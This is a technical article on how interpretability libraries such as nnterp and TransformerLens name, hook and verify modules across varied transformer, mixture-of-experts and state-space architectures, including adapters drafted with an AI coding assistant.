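Dumas wrote nnterp so researchers could use a common interface and still run the Hugging Face code. Its main class, `StandardizedTransformer`, extends nnsight's model wrapper and renames the modules when it loads a model.

| nnterp | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| `embed_tokens` | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
| `layers` | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
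| `self_attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| `ln_final` | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |
| `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

The table is shorter than the one for TransformerLens because nnterp renames whole modules and leaves the weights in their original shapes. In the paper, Dumas lists access to queries, keys, values and the MLP's hidden activations as future work. Researchers have to access these through the model's own names, which remain available.

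Renaming modules wouldn't have helped with version 4.54, because `layers[8]` can return a tuple or a tensor just as `transformer.h[8]` can. nnterp therefore also has the accessors `layers_input[i]` and `layers_output[i]`, with matching pairs for attention and the MLP. The library detects whether a model's layers return tuples and unpacks them if they do, so the accessors always return the tensor. In the patching example, the researcher could read from or assign to `model.layers_output[8][:, -1]` in both GPT-2 and Llama.

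For a model with unfamiliar names, the user can supply a `RenameConfig`, which lists the module that plays each role. This only works if the module exists. Meta's OPT models have no single MLP module, so the configuration includes an option to leave the MLP out, according to nnterp's *Documentation*. As of a development release of nnsight 0.5, nnsight's cache, which collects activations from many modules at once, stored them under the model's original names even when the user had selected the modules through nnterp.

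### Checks at loading

nnterp runs a set of quick tests each time it loads a model. Dumas lists four:

1. Module outputs have the expected shapes.
2. Attention weights sum to 1.
3. Interventions affect the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality. (By default, a skipped layer's input becomes its output.)

Dumas reports that this validation caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. The shape test alone would catch it, because `output[0]` now gives a tensor with two axes instead of the required three.

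The tests are less reliable for checking that a name refers to the right place. The residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output all have the same shape, and changing any of them changes the prediction, so the first and third tests would still pass if nnterp attached a name to the wrong one. Dumas calls the tests sanity checks and says they don't formally guarantee correctness. NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing* says only that a model that loads successfully is "probably working correctly".

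nnterp runs its attention tests only if the user has asked for attention weights. It also has to skip some other tests if the user sets it not to load the model's weights locally, as is recommended for running the model remotely. It warns users if nobody has run the test suite with their versions of nnsight and Transformers, and they can run it themselves with one command.

Dumas's paper lists nnterp's coverage as more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families in the abstract and introduction, but as 21 families in the validation section. The appendix lists 26 model classes, four of which are versions of Gemma, so the number of families depends on how models are grouped. All these figures are far below TransformerBridge's total, but Dumas lists only classes that passed testing, while TransformerLens has yet to verify most of the models it supports.

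### Why attention weights are fragile

To change a model's attention weights, code has to intervene partway through the attention module's forward function, after the softmax produces the weights and before the module uses them to combine the value vectors. An ordinary PyTorch hook runs only before or after a whole module, so it can't do this. nnsight's `.source` feature rewrites the forward function so that outside code can read or replace the result of each operation inside it.

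The names of these operations come from the function's code. In GPT-2's attention module, for instance, `attention_interface_0` is the call that computes attention. nnterp has a default rule for finding the attention weights and separate rules for Bloom, GPT-2 and GPT-J. If Hugging Face's developers rename a variable or reorganize the function, a rule can stop working even though the model still computes the same thing. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0*, for example, warns that any code that refers to `self.rotary_fn` inside an attention module will break.

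Like TransformerBridge, nnterp can expose attention weights only with the slower eager attention, so setting `enable_attention_probs=True` switches the model to that version. Requesting a faster implementation at the same time raises an error. Eager attention carries out the arithmetic differently, so its results can differ from the default implementation's by small rounding errors. With this setting, the claim that nnterp preserves the original behaviour applies to Hugging Face's eager version of the model.

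Even when a rule works, nnterp can read the attention weights at the wrong point in the calculation. NDIF cautions that a model might transform the weights again after nnterp reads them and before the model uses them, and it advises users to check by printing the source code. nnterp can check that the table of weights has one row and one column per token for every head, that each row sums to 1, and that changing the table changes the logits, but a table that the model later rescales could pass all of these checks. In Dumas's list, four of the 26 classes still lacked full support for attention weights, including the one for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

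### Interventions as configuration

pyvene, a library that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2024, takes a declarative approach. The researcher specifies an intervention scheme in a configuration, and pyvene attaches hooks to the PyTorch modules to collect or overwrite their activations. With nnsight, she writes the steps herself. A configuration is easier to compare with another one or to reuse for a standard experiment, whereas code suits an experiment that no existing scheme covers.

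Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe pyvene as operating at a higher level of abstraction than nnsight and note that it can run as a layer over nnsight, which Wu has implemented. In their timings on Llama-3.1-8B, patching took 0.348 seconds with pyvene and 0.335 with nnsight, so speed is little reason to choose one over the other.

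## What do the tools assume about architecture, and what happens when a model differs?

A tool can use the same component names for every model only if the models have roughly the same structure. TransformerLens uses a template for a typical decoder-only model: `embed`, a list of `blocks`, `ln_final` and `unembed`. Each block contains `ln1`, `attn`, `ln2` and `mlp`. nnterp's names follow the same outline but omit the two norms inside each block. GPT-2 and Llama both fit this outline, even though they encode position and normalize differently.

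Researchers who use these names make assumptions about the model's computation. When they split a logit into contributions from each component, they assume that a block's output equals its input plus the outputs of attention and the MLP. When they treat the input of `ln2` as the residual stream after attention, they assume that attention finishes before the MLP starts. When they loop over `attn.hook_pattern`, they assume that every layer has a table of attention weights. These assumptions all hold for GPT-2, but each fails in some widely used model family.

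| Design | Example | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped queries | Qwen3 | Every head has its own keys and values |
| Parallel block | Pythia | The MLP reads a stream that includes attention's output |
| Norm after each part | OLMo 2 | Attention and the MLP read normalized vectors |
| Mixture of experts | Mixtral | Every token passes through the same MLP |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V3 | One matrix maps the stream straight to the keys |
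| Hybrid | Qwen3-Next | Every layer has attention weights |
| State-space model | Mamba | The model has attention at all |
| Vision-language model | Qwen3-VL | Only the blocks write to the stream |

When a model doesn't fit a tool's assumptions, the code may crash, or it may produce wrong numbers without raising an error. A hook may be missing, or it may cover too much computation to be useful. A hook may also work correctly but return a different quantity from the one it returned on the previous model.

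### Crashes

Most crashes occur because the wrapper and the model's own code use different formats. The TransformerLens repository notes contain many examples. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, joins its attention module's output to a Python list, which fails if a wrapper returns a tuple. HyenaDNA, a model of DNA sequences that uses long convolutions instead of attention, failed under `run_with_cache` because that function requested attention weights from every model. In Idefics3, which takes images as well as text, the wrapper's LayerNorm returned the right numbers in a memory layout that the next operation couldn't handle. The developers have dealt with all three problems.

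In models with grouped-query attention, code that assumes each query head has its own key head can crash for some heads and give wrong results for others. Several query heads share one key head in these models, so the `W_K` in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* has one matrix per key head. Suppose a layer has 32 query heads and eight key heads, and a script multiplies `W_Q[h]` by the transpose of `W_K[h]` to study what head h attends to. The script crashes at head 20 because there is no key head 20. It runs at head 5, but it uses key head 5 instead of key head 1, which head 5 shares with heads 4, 6 and 7. A researcher who looked only at the first eight heads would see no error, but only the result for head 0 would be correct.

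### Missing and opaque hooks

Sometimes a hook is missing because the quantity doesn't exist. GPT-J, Pythia, Phi, Cohere's models and some versions of Falcon run attention and the MLP in parallel. Leaving normalization aside, each block computes

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h(ℓ−1))

In a parallel block, attention and the MLP take the same input, so the residual stream never includes attention's output without the MLP's. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* has a separate class for these blocks, without `hook_resid_mid`. A tool could add attention's output to the block's input and provide the sum as `hook_resid_mid`, but replacing that sum would have no effect because no part of the model uses it.

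Latent attention, the design in DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models, removes several other hooks. Instead of computing keys and values directly from the input x, it first compresses x into a shorter vector and then expands that vector into both:

c = W_down x,  k = W_K′ c,  v = W_V′ c

The queries also pass through two matrices, which can't be multiplied into a single W_Q because there is a norm between them. TransformerLens therefore omits the hooks for the separate inputs to queries, keys and values. An experiment that changes only the input to the keys has no direct equivalent here. Researchers can patch c, which changes the keys and values together, or patch the keys after the expansion.

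Most of what happens inside the MLP is hard to access in mixture-of-experts models. OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and sends each token to eight of them. According to TransformerLens, the Hugging Face code stores the experts' weights in large three-dimensional tensors, with no separate module for each expert, so an ordinary hook can't attach to one expert's hidden values. TransformerLens exposes the layer's input, its output and the router's scores, which determine which experts process each token.

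Even with better access, the source prompt and the destination prompt in an activation patch may go to different experts. If only the source run used expert 12, the destination run has no hidden values from that expert for the patch to replace. The researcher would have to force the routing as well, and the experiment would then test two changes at once.

The layer's output can also have an unexpected shape. Llama 4's expert layer merges the batch and position axes into one, and the TransformerLens adapter separates them again. nnsight returns the merged version, so `[:, -1]` doesn't select the last position, as also happened in Transformers 4.54.

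Hybrid models lack attention weights in most of their layers. Qwen3-Next has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_next module*. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing the current token with each of them. In a 48-layer model with this ratio, only 12 layers would have attention weights to read. A result such as "attention to the subject peaks in the middle layers" would rest on a few layers, spaced four apart.

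### Hooks that exist but don't run

A hook can also be listed but not run at every step. Mamba models contain a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. TransformerLens attaches a hook to that module, but during generation the Hugging Face code reads the convolution's weights directly instead of calling the module, so the hook runs only on the prompt. An intervention there would change how the model processes the prompt but not how it processes the tokens it generates.

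The gated MLP, which Llama and Gemma use, is a more common case. According to the same documentation, the hooks on its hidden values run only in compatibility mode with processed weights. By default, TransformerBridge calls the whole MLP as one unit, and only the hooks on its input and output run.

If a hook function meant to zero some neurons never runs, the logits stay exactly the same, and the researcher could conclude that the neurons don't matter. An effect of exactly zero is therefore suspicious, and having the function count how often it runs is a useful check.

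### Wrong numbers without an error

Silent errors mostly come from code that rebuilds part of the model's computation, such as code that splits a fused matrix. GPT-2's matrix for queries, keys and values divides into three equal blocks. GPT-NeoX also has one matrix, but according to TransformerLens, it stores the query, key and value rows head by head. With two heads, the order is Q0, K0, V0, Q1, K1, V1. Code written for GPT-2 would cut this into (Q0, K0), (V0, Q1) and (K1, V1), and each piece would have the right shape. CodeGen's matrix has four partitions, each with queries first, then values, then keys.

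Rotary embeddings allow a subtler version of the same mistake. They rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, faster for some pairs than for others. Llama pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half, while ERNIE 4.5 pairs neighbouring coordinates. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.ernie4_5.rope_utils* implements ERNIE's pairing by mapping [x0, x1] to [−x1, x0].

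Suppose the query is (1, 2, 3, 4), at a position where the first pair has turned by 90° and the second has barely moved. The key is also (1, 2, 3, 4), but at position 0, where neither pair has turned.

| | Half-split pairs (Llama) | Adjacent pairs (ERNIE 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | (1, 3) and (2, 4) | (1, 2) and (3, 4) |
| First pair after the turn | (−3, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Rotated query | (−3, 2, 1, 4) | (−2, 1, 3, 4) |
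| Dot product with the key | 20 | 25 |

Here, attention divides the dot product by 2, the square root of the vector's length, and then applies the softmax. After the division, the score is 10 under the other convention and 12.5 under the adjacent convention. If the scores at other positions stay the same, the adjacent convention makes this position's weight relative to each of them about 12 times as large.

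Simple checks can miss the difference. Comparing norms won't reveal it, because both rotated vectors have the same norm as the original. If the query and the key are at the same position, they undergo the same rotation and their dot product is 30 under either convention, so a one-token prompt would give the right answer.

The two conventions work equally well as long as the weights and the code match. Instead of changing the code, a developer can convert a model from adjacent to half-split pairs by reordering the rows of its query and key matrices, so that coordinates (1, 2, 3, 4) become (1, 3, 2, 4). The error of up to 13.6 logits in TransformerLens came from applying Llama's pairing to ERNIE's weights. An error of that size in one logit changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of about 800,000. The developers fixed it by making the reconstruction follow a setting for adjacent pairs.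 The adapter for GLM, another family that pairs adjacent coordinates, uses the same setting.

The code for latent attention had the same fault in a less visible form. It read the setting for the pairing but never applied it, and one component's output was off by about 0.005. The developers verified the fix on a tiny model with random weights, so the size of the error is weak evidence of how the fault would have affected a trained model.

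In a standard transformer, the attention heads' outputs go directly into the output matrix W_O. Microsoft's BitNet applies an RMSNorm to them first, and another to the MLP's hidden values before the MLP's last matrix. TransformerLens's shared attention code had no place for the norm before W_O, and without it the logits were off by hundreds. The fix added a step before W_O that an adapter can fill in.

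The norm also complicates the analysis. In a standard model, the attention output is a sum of one term per head. In BitNet, the norm divides all the heads' outputs by a number that depends on all of them, so removing one head makes the others' contributions grow or shrink. Researchers can treat the divisor as fixed, as they do for the final norm in direct logit attribution, but they must then justify another approximation.

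An analysis can also give wrong results on a model that loads correctly. Cohere's models multiply their logits by a constant, 1/16 by default, after the output matrix. A logit lens built in nnsight from only the final norm and the output matrix omits this step, so its logits are 16 times too large. The ranking of tokens doesn't change, but the probabilities do. With only two candidate tokens, a true logit difference of 0.5 gives the leading token a probability of 62%, while the uncorrected difference of 8 gives it 99.97%. The predictions at every intermediate layer would look far more certain than they are. TransformerLens avoids this by folding the constant into the output matrix during weight processing.

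NVIDIA's Nemotron stores its norm's multipliers as offsets from 1, so a stored value of 0.1 means "multiply by 1.1". A generic LayerNorm would multiply by 0.1. The TransformerLens adapter therefore calls the original norm and disables folding, which would also treat the stored value as the full multiplier.

Occasionally the developers accept a discrepancy between their version of a model and the original. The code for some OLMo models limits the size of queries, keys and values in a way that conflicts with hooks that read gradients. TransformerLens omits the limit, and its developers explain that the thresholds, typically 100 or more, rarely take effect. This is reasonable for most studies, but the omission could matter for those of extreme activations.

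### The right computation on the wrong text

Developers train many models with a special token at the start of every text, and TransformerLens can add this token automatically. Qwen's tokenizers have no such token, so for Qwen2.5-VL, a Qwen model that takes images, the library fell back on inserting the marker that ends a chat turn. The 3-billion-parameter version treated the turn as over and generated nothing until the library's developers fixed the default.

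The extra token shifts every position by one, so a patch at position 3 lands on a different word, and the rest of the prompt follows an end-of-turn marker. Comparing activations on identical tokens would not reveal the error, because the model processes the tokens it receives correctly. An analysis that generates no text might not reveal it either. Printing the tokens before the first experiment would expose it and takes one line of code.

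An error can also appear only on image inputs. Qwen2.5-VL gives each image token a position in time, height and width, and divides the rotary pairs among the three. The TransformerLens developers note that their standard rotary code would be right for text but wrong for images, so they use the Hugging Face code for this model's attention.

The developers made the same choice for Llama 4, where some layers have no position encoding and others restrict attention to chunks of the text. They decide for each model family whether to risk wrong numbers or do without some hooks.

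### One name, several quantities

The page on TransformerBridge's structure lists `attn.hook_out` both as the attention output and as the residual stream after attention, with an old name for each. In the code, however, the TransformerLens block class points only the first old name, `hook_attn_out`, to `attn.hook_out`. It points the second, `hook_resid_mid`, to `ln2.hook_in`. So for a standard block, `attn.hook_out` is what attention adds to the residual stream, and the page's second description is wrong.

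The toy model from the section on TransformerLens shows the effect of the mistake. Suppose its one layer is an attention layer. The stream enters as (4, 3), attention writes (1, −2), and the stream leaves as (5, 1). A researcher who believes the second description might save (5, 1) and write it into `attn.hook_out`. The model then adds it to the incoming stream and gets (9, 4), which counts the embedding twice.

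The second description does fit BLOOM in its original form. BLOOM's attention module takes the incoming residual stream as an extra argument, as TransformerLens documents, and the Hugging Face code adds the attention output to that stream before the module returns. Reading the module's output in nnsight therefore gives the residual stream after attention, whereas the output of Llama's attention module is only attention's contribution.

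Norms cause similar confusion. In Llama, `post_attention_layernorm` comes after attention but normalizes the stream on its way into the MLP, so its input is the stream. OLMo 2 uses the same name for a norm on attention's output:

m = h + Norm(Attn(h))

h′ = m + Norm(MLP(m))

Here the input to `post_attention_layernorm` is Attn(h), which differs from what attention adds to the stream because the norm rescales it first. GLM-4 has norms in both places. It uses the name `post_attention_layernorm` as Llama does and calls the other norm `post_self_attn_layernorm`.

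TransformerLens has this problem too, despite its common names. Its adapter for OLMo 2 assigns `ln2` to the norm after the MLP, whose input is MLP(m). The default `hook_resid_mid` points to the input of `ln2`, so it would return MLP(m) instead of m, and an adapter has to override it. In OLMo 2, `mlp.hook_in` is the safer choice because the MLP reads the stream directly. Overrides can also make two hooks differ that would otherwise return the same tensor. The documentation's example points `hook_attn_out` to a norm after attention, so in a model with that setting it no longer matches `attn.hook_out`.

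Other names change meaning as well:

| Name | In one model | In another |
|---|---|---|
| `mlp.hook_post` | The MLP's hidden values (GPT-2) | The whole layer's output (Mixtral) |
| `mlp.hook_pre` | Hidden values before the nonlinearity (GPT-2) | The layer's input (Mixtral) |
| `embed.hook_out` | Embeddings before scaling (Marian) | Embeddings after scaling (M2M100) |
| Output of `q_proj` | Queries (Qwen3) | Queries and gate values (Qwen3.5) |

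The first row is the most likely to mislead. In a dense model, entry 3,000 of `mlp.hook_post` is a neuron, which may respond to something recognizable, but in a mixture-of-experts model it is a coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the stream. A script that looks for the most active neurons would run on both, but on the mixture-of-experts model it would list these coordinates instead of neurons.

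Marian and M2M100 are translation models that multiply their embeddings by the square root of the residual stream's width. Marian does this after the embedding module, and M2M100 does it inside. At a width of 1,024, embedding norms measured at the module's output would therefore differ by a factor of 32 even if the models were otherwise alike.

### What "attention pattern" can mean for Mamba-2

Mamba-2 has no attention, but researchers may still want to know which earlier tokens each position draws on. TransformerLens can compute a table that answers roughly this question. Each head of a Mamba-2 layer keeps a matrix S as its memory and updates it at every token:

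S_t = a_t S_(t−1) + d_t x_t B_tᵀ

y_t = S_t C_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the head's input at token t, and y_t is its output. The vectors B_t and C_t control what the head writes to memory and what it reads back. The number a_t, between 0 and 1, is how much of the old memory survives, d_t is a step size that scales the new entry, and D passes some of the input straight through. Substituting the first line into itself gives the output as a sum over earlier tokens:

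y_i = Σ_(j≤i) L_ij (C_i · B_j) d_j x_j + D x_i, where L_ij = a_(j+1) × … × a_i

This resembles attention, where r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. C acts as the query, B as the key and x as the value, while L reduces the weight of older tokens. In TransformerLens, the function `compute_effective_attention` returns M = L ⊙ (C Bᵀ), with zeros for later tokens. The documentation cites *The Hidden Attention of Mamba*, by Ali and colleagues, for the equivalence. M omits the step sizes d_j by default, but an option includes them.

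If half the memory survives each step, then at the third token of a text, L is 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the first, second and third tokens. If the products C₃ · B_j are 4, −1 and 1, the third row of M is (1, −0.5, 1). With step sizes of 0.5, 1 and 1, the version that includes them is (0.5, −0.5, 1). The sum that the model computes uses these second coefficients, so the first token's coefficient is half the third's, although the default version shows them as equal.

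Both rows differ from ordinary attention patterns. Their entries can be negative and don't have to sum to 1 (the first row sums to 1.5), so measures such as entropy, which treat a row as a probability distribution, make no sense here. The x_j have also passed through the convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, so the entry for token 2 reflects some information from token 1.

Interventions also differ. Replacing a transformer's attention weights changes its output, but Mamba-2 never builds the corresponding table, M. TransformerLens computes M after the run from saved activations, so editing it does not affect the output. A researcher who wants to cut the link between two tokens has to change B, C or the step sizes instead. M also has an entry for every pair of tokens, and the documentation recommends computing it only for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

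### How far the template stretches

TransformerLens now covers several designs that keep the common hook names but change the computation around them. Google's Gemma 3n, for example, uses a technique called AltUp, in which each block works on several versions of the residual stream stacked in one four-axis tensor. TransformerLens provides the full stack at `hook_in` and `hook_out`, and the one active version, with the usual three axes, at `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post`. On most models, the `hook_resid` names are older aliases for `hook_in` and `hook_out`, but here they return different tensors. Comparing only the active version with Llama's residual stream leaves out information carried by the other versions.

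Qwen3-VL is an exception to the rule that only the blocks write to the residual stream. Between early blocks, it adds features from several depths of its image encoder to the language model's stream at the image tokens. As a result, `blocks.1.hook_in` can differ from `blocks.0.hook_out` at an image token, and contributions from attention and the MLPs won't add up to the final stream. The addition is a line of code in the loop over layers, outside any module, so no hook covers it, but the TransformerLens adapter provides hooks on the features before the model adds them. Subtracting the value at `blocks.0.hook_out` from the value at `blocks.1.hook_in` also gives the term added between those two blocks.

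Laguna, a coding model from poolside, scales each attention head's output with a learned gate, and its number of heads varies by layer, so the usual heat map of layers against heads has no fixed width. TransformerLens runs Laguna's attention with the original code and provides hooks on the projections and the gate. It omits the conversions that give each head its own matrix, because they assume one head count for the whole model. Layers differ more in AI2's OLMo Hybrid. Its full-attention layers normalize after each sublayer, as in OLMo 2, while its linear-attention layers normalize before, so the name `ln1` exists in only some layers.

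Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model from the University of Hong Kong, fits the template exactly and still breaks an analysis. Its developers started from Qwen2.5 and kept the same modules, so every name from Qwen2 works. But Dream generates text by repeatedly filling in and refining a whole passage, and each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. In the Colosseum experiment, a patch at the last token left the streams at "Colosseum" unchanged, because earlier positions in that model can't attend to later ones. In Dream, the next layer can carry the patched information back to "Colosseum", so the same patch at the same hook point no longer isolates one position.

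## How is a new model added and checked, and can AI systems do the work?

To add a model family to TransformerLens, a developer writes an architecture adapter and compares the wrapped model with the Hugging Face original. In 2026, the project began using an AI system to write adapters. One is for Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter open-weight model from ByteDance. It is a simple example because the model is close to Llama.

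### Writing an adapter

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* tells developers to start with the two Hugging Face files that define the model's modules and configuration, and to read every forward function. It asks them to note the order of operations in each block, which layers have biases, how the attention heads share keys, and anything unusual, such as an extra scaling factor. According to the guide, the biggest waste of time is writing code before understanding the architecture.

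Nearly every new model is a variant of an older one, so the developer then picks the closest existing adapter and lists the differences. For example, Seed-OSS has Llama's layout, but its configuration can turn the attention and MLP biases on or off, and its adapter adds no special token at the start of a text.

Most of the remaining work is copying names correctly. Two models with the same norm may store its constant ε as `variance_epsilon` in one and `rms_norm_eps` in the other, and the final norm may be at `model.norm` or `model.final_layernorm`. If the developer forgets to set the number of key heads, the library reshapes the weights as if every query head had its own key head.

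The developer also has to register the adapter under the class name in the model's configuration, here `SeedOssForCausalLM`. The guide calls a missing registration the most common silent failure, because the adapter exists but the loader can't find it. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how a separate package can supply an adapter without changing the library. If TransformerLens already has an adapter for that architecture, it keeps its own unless the user's code explicitly registers the replacement.

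### The verification suite

The developer then runs `verify_models`, which by default goes through the first four of the seven phases in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module*.

| Phase | Comparison |
|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge against the original Hugging Face model |
| 2 | The bridge against HookedTransformer, both with unprocessed weights |
| 3 | The bridge against HookedTransformer, both with processed weights |
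| 4 | Legibility of the bridge's generated text, as measured by GPT-2 Medium |
| 5 and 6 | Each weight-processing step alone, then in combination (optional) |
| 7 | Behaviour on images, for models that accept them |

Each phase gives a score from 0 to 100. In phases 1 to 3, the score seems to be the percentage of tests passed. For example, an MPT model scored 92.3 in phase 2. According to the commit notes, it fell short of 100 because one hook test failed, which fits 12 passes out of 13.

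TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.schemas module* defines the status codes for models: 0 for unverified, 1 for verified, 2 for skipped and 3 for failed. Models are usually skipped because they need more memory than the machine has. The developers later added a provisional status for models tested without the Hugging Face reference.

The developers tested a miniature version of Seed-OSS with random weights. According to the commit notes in the TransformerLens repository, the miniature scored 100 in each of the first three phases and 74 in the fourth. The full model kept status 0. Phase 1 holds two copies of a model in memory, so the full Seed-OSS would need about 288 GB at four bytes per parameter.

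### What a pass shows

Phase 1 gives the most direct evidence because it compares the bridge with the model people actually use. Agreement is stronger evidence when the adapter recomputes more of the model. The Laguna adapter leaves attention to the Hugging Face code, and the outputs matched exactly. This shows that the wrapper doesn't disturb the model, but it doesn't test a reimplementation of attention, since the same code ran on both sides. Matching logits also wouldn't reveal two hooks with swapped names, and nnterp's loading checks can miss that error too.

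Phases 2 and 3 are weaker for new architectures because HookedTransformer usually has no version of the model to compare against. The guide's recommended command therefore includes the option `--no-ht-reference`, which drops that comparison and leaves tests of the hooks and caches. TransformerLens reports that this left compatibility mode untested, because the only two benchmarks that switched it on also required HookedTransformer and so didn't run. GLM scored 100 in phase 3 even though it crashed in compatibility mode, and StarCoder2 scored 100 even though its log-probabilities were out of tolerance.

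A verified model may also have skipped a phase that it would fail. VaultGemma, a Google model trained with a privacy guarantee, gave logits that differed by 9.6 in compatibility mode, even with every weight-processing step disabled. The developers excluded phase 3 for this architecture, recorded why in the adapter and marked the model as verified. That is reasonable for someone using the unprocessed weights, but someone who needs compatibility mode would have to check more than the status code.

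Phase 4 scores are weak evidence about the adapter. Meta's translation model M2M100 scored 38.6 because the test didn't specify a target language, even though the model's output matched the original token for token. A miniature Mistral 3 model labelled as random scored 97. The score for a BART summarization model rose from 67.0 to 78.7 between runs after a code cleanup, and the developers attributed the change to randomness in text generation.

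### Adapters written with Claude

When Larson announced version 3.0 in April 2026, he was working on a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face architecture name. He described it as a step towards possibly automating adapter creation altogether. By July, the developers had added files to support "agentic workflows", in which an AI system carries out a task over many steps, and revised them after two end-to-end tests. The repository also has instructions for coding agents in AGENTS.md files, a common format. One of these files, TransformerLens' *Tests*, lists the shared test models and sets the random seeds to 42.

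The largest result so far is a set of changes titled "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep". Its commit messages list Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as co-author of adapters for 56 new architecture classes, not counting alternative names for existing ones. The adapters cover translation models, audio models, a DNA model and several mixture-of-experts models.

The sweep also exposed faults that were already in the library. These include the dropout, MPT and latent-attention bugs from earlier sections, as well as several others:

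| Model | Older fault |
|---|---|
| Seed-OSS | Tokenizer code crashed on special tokens that contain a colon |
| Bamba | Text generation passed hybrid models a cache argument meant for Mamba-1 and crashed |
| IndicBART | Text generation crashed if the configuration left the starting token empty |
| Florence-2 | Wrapped image encoders failed when they received an image |
| HyenaDNA | The suite ran generation tests on models marked as unable to generate |

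Another bug was in the registry itself. Reading a model's record and saving it again erased its scores from phases 4, 7 and 8.

More than 30 of the 56 classes passed verification on trained weights when the developers first added them, which is good evidence that Claude can help produce working adapters. It is weaker evidence that Claude could do so alone, because a co-author credit doesn't show who made which decisions. One of the code reviews described in the notes led to a rewrite that cut six nearly identical adapters from 948 lines to 282. Later commits without a Claude credit fix flaws in the Llama 4 and Marian adapters, which had both scored 100 in phase 1.

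Faster writing hasn't cleared the backlog of unsupported architectures either. When the developers updated their list partway through the sweep, 49 of the previous 514 had dropped off, but 19 new ones had appeared, leaving 484.

### Testing on miniature models

For about 20 of the 56 classes, the initial check used a miniature model with random or untrained weights. This is still stricter than some projects require. vLLM's *Unit Testing*, for instance, requires a test that loads dummy weights to check that the model can start, whereas the TransformerLens suite also compares numbers.

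A miniature quickly reveals wrong module names and many tensor shape errors. The miniature of GLM-4V, a vision-language model, has a single key head, so code that reshaped the biases by the number of query heads failed immediately. Developers can also build a miniature to test an unusual design. For Laguna, they gave successive layers four, eight, four and eight heads and mixed ordinary MLPs with expert layers. The Seed-OSS miniature revealed the dropout bug because its configuration happened to set dropout to 0.1.

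Errors that depend on trained values are harder to catch this way. Before training, a norm's multipliers are usually all 1. If a faulty conversion applied a multiplier twice, the miniature would still multiply by 1, but a trained model with a multiplier of 2 would multiply by 4. Something similar may explain why the Trinity miniature passed in compatibility mode and the trained model failed.

Miniatures also cause false alarms. Every public GLM-4V miniature lacks an output matrix, so Hugging Face fills one in at random each time it loads the model, and two copies of the same model give different outputs. The Llama 4 miniature had unusable values in its expert weights, which made even the original output invalid until the developers replaced those values. In the Bamba miniature, the top two logits at one position differed by less than 0.003. The original model's results varied by up to 0.019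 depending on whether it reused its cache, which was enough to change the generated token.

The developers then tested 67 more models of up to roughly 10 billion parameters, the limit of their hardware, and 46 passed. At least five of the classes first tested on miniatures have now passed at full size, including Falcon-Mamba and Qwen2-Audio. MiniMax-M2, Llama 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash were too large, so they have still been tested only as miniatures. Anyone with the hardware to study these models should first compare the logits with those from Hugging Face. If the study needs compatibility mode, they should then compare the loss before and after switching it on.

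### State-space models

In June 2026, the TransformerLens README said the suite didn't cover state-space models such as Mamba because the suite had "transformer-shaped assumptions" about hook names, norm folding and the parts of a block. The developers relied on 81 separate tests for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 instead. They wrote that extending the suite would take a dedicated rewrite.

By early September, TransformerLens had extended its test suite for transformers to cover state-space models. According to the newer TransformerLens README, phases 1 to 4 now apply to both versions of Mamba and to several hybrids, including Qwen3-Next, but without the comparisons to HookedTransformer. A miniature version of Falcon-Mamba scored 100 in the first three phases, and the 7-billion-parameter model passed later. The README still labels Mamba support experimental.

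Falcon-Mamba normalizes three quantities that Mamba-1 does not. As a control, the developers hid this step from the library's recomputation. The error rose from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, which shows that the test can detect when the step is missing.

### Keeping adapters working

An adapter that passes today can fail after an update to Hugging Face Transformers. Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes version 5 as the first major release in five years, with 1,200 commits since the previous minor release and many old features removed. Hugging Face switched from minor releases every five weeks to weekly ones. The library had reached version 5.22 by 29 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

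TransformerLens has needed repairs to keep up with changes in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Version 5 of Transformers moved a rotary-embedding setting and changed how tokenizers decode batches. It also changed the router scores in mixture-of-experts models so that they cover only the selected experts. An analysis that looks up expert 40 by its position in the list would fail or read the wrong score. Version 5.13 later required fixes to the names of Mamba's layers.

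TransformerLens also changes its own interface. Larson lists four loading options that the bridge dropped, including one for loading only the first few layers. Short model names such as `gpt2` still work but trigger a warning, and the next major version will require the full name, `openai-community/gpt2`.

Few people do this maintenance. Bryce Meyer, the previous lead maintainer, sought money for the bridge through Manifund. He asked for $10,000 for two months of his work and $3,000 for a contributor he mentored, and said that $30,000 would cover his work through the end of 2025. Neel Nanda funded the first two months, and Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time work until the end of the year. He then had to step back, and Larson took over. One supporter of the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library. AI-written adapters could ease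 the maintainers' workload, but each one adds code that someone has to keep compatible with weekly releases.

### What to record for a rerun

A verified model may not work with the versions a researcher has installed. The records in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verification module* have fields for the date and the TransformerLens version, but not for the Transformers version or the revision of the weights. Maintainers can mark a record as invalid and give a reason.

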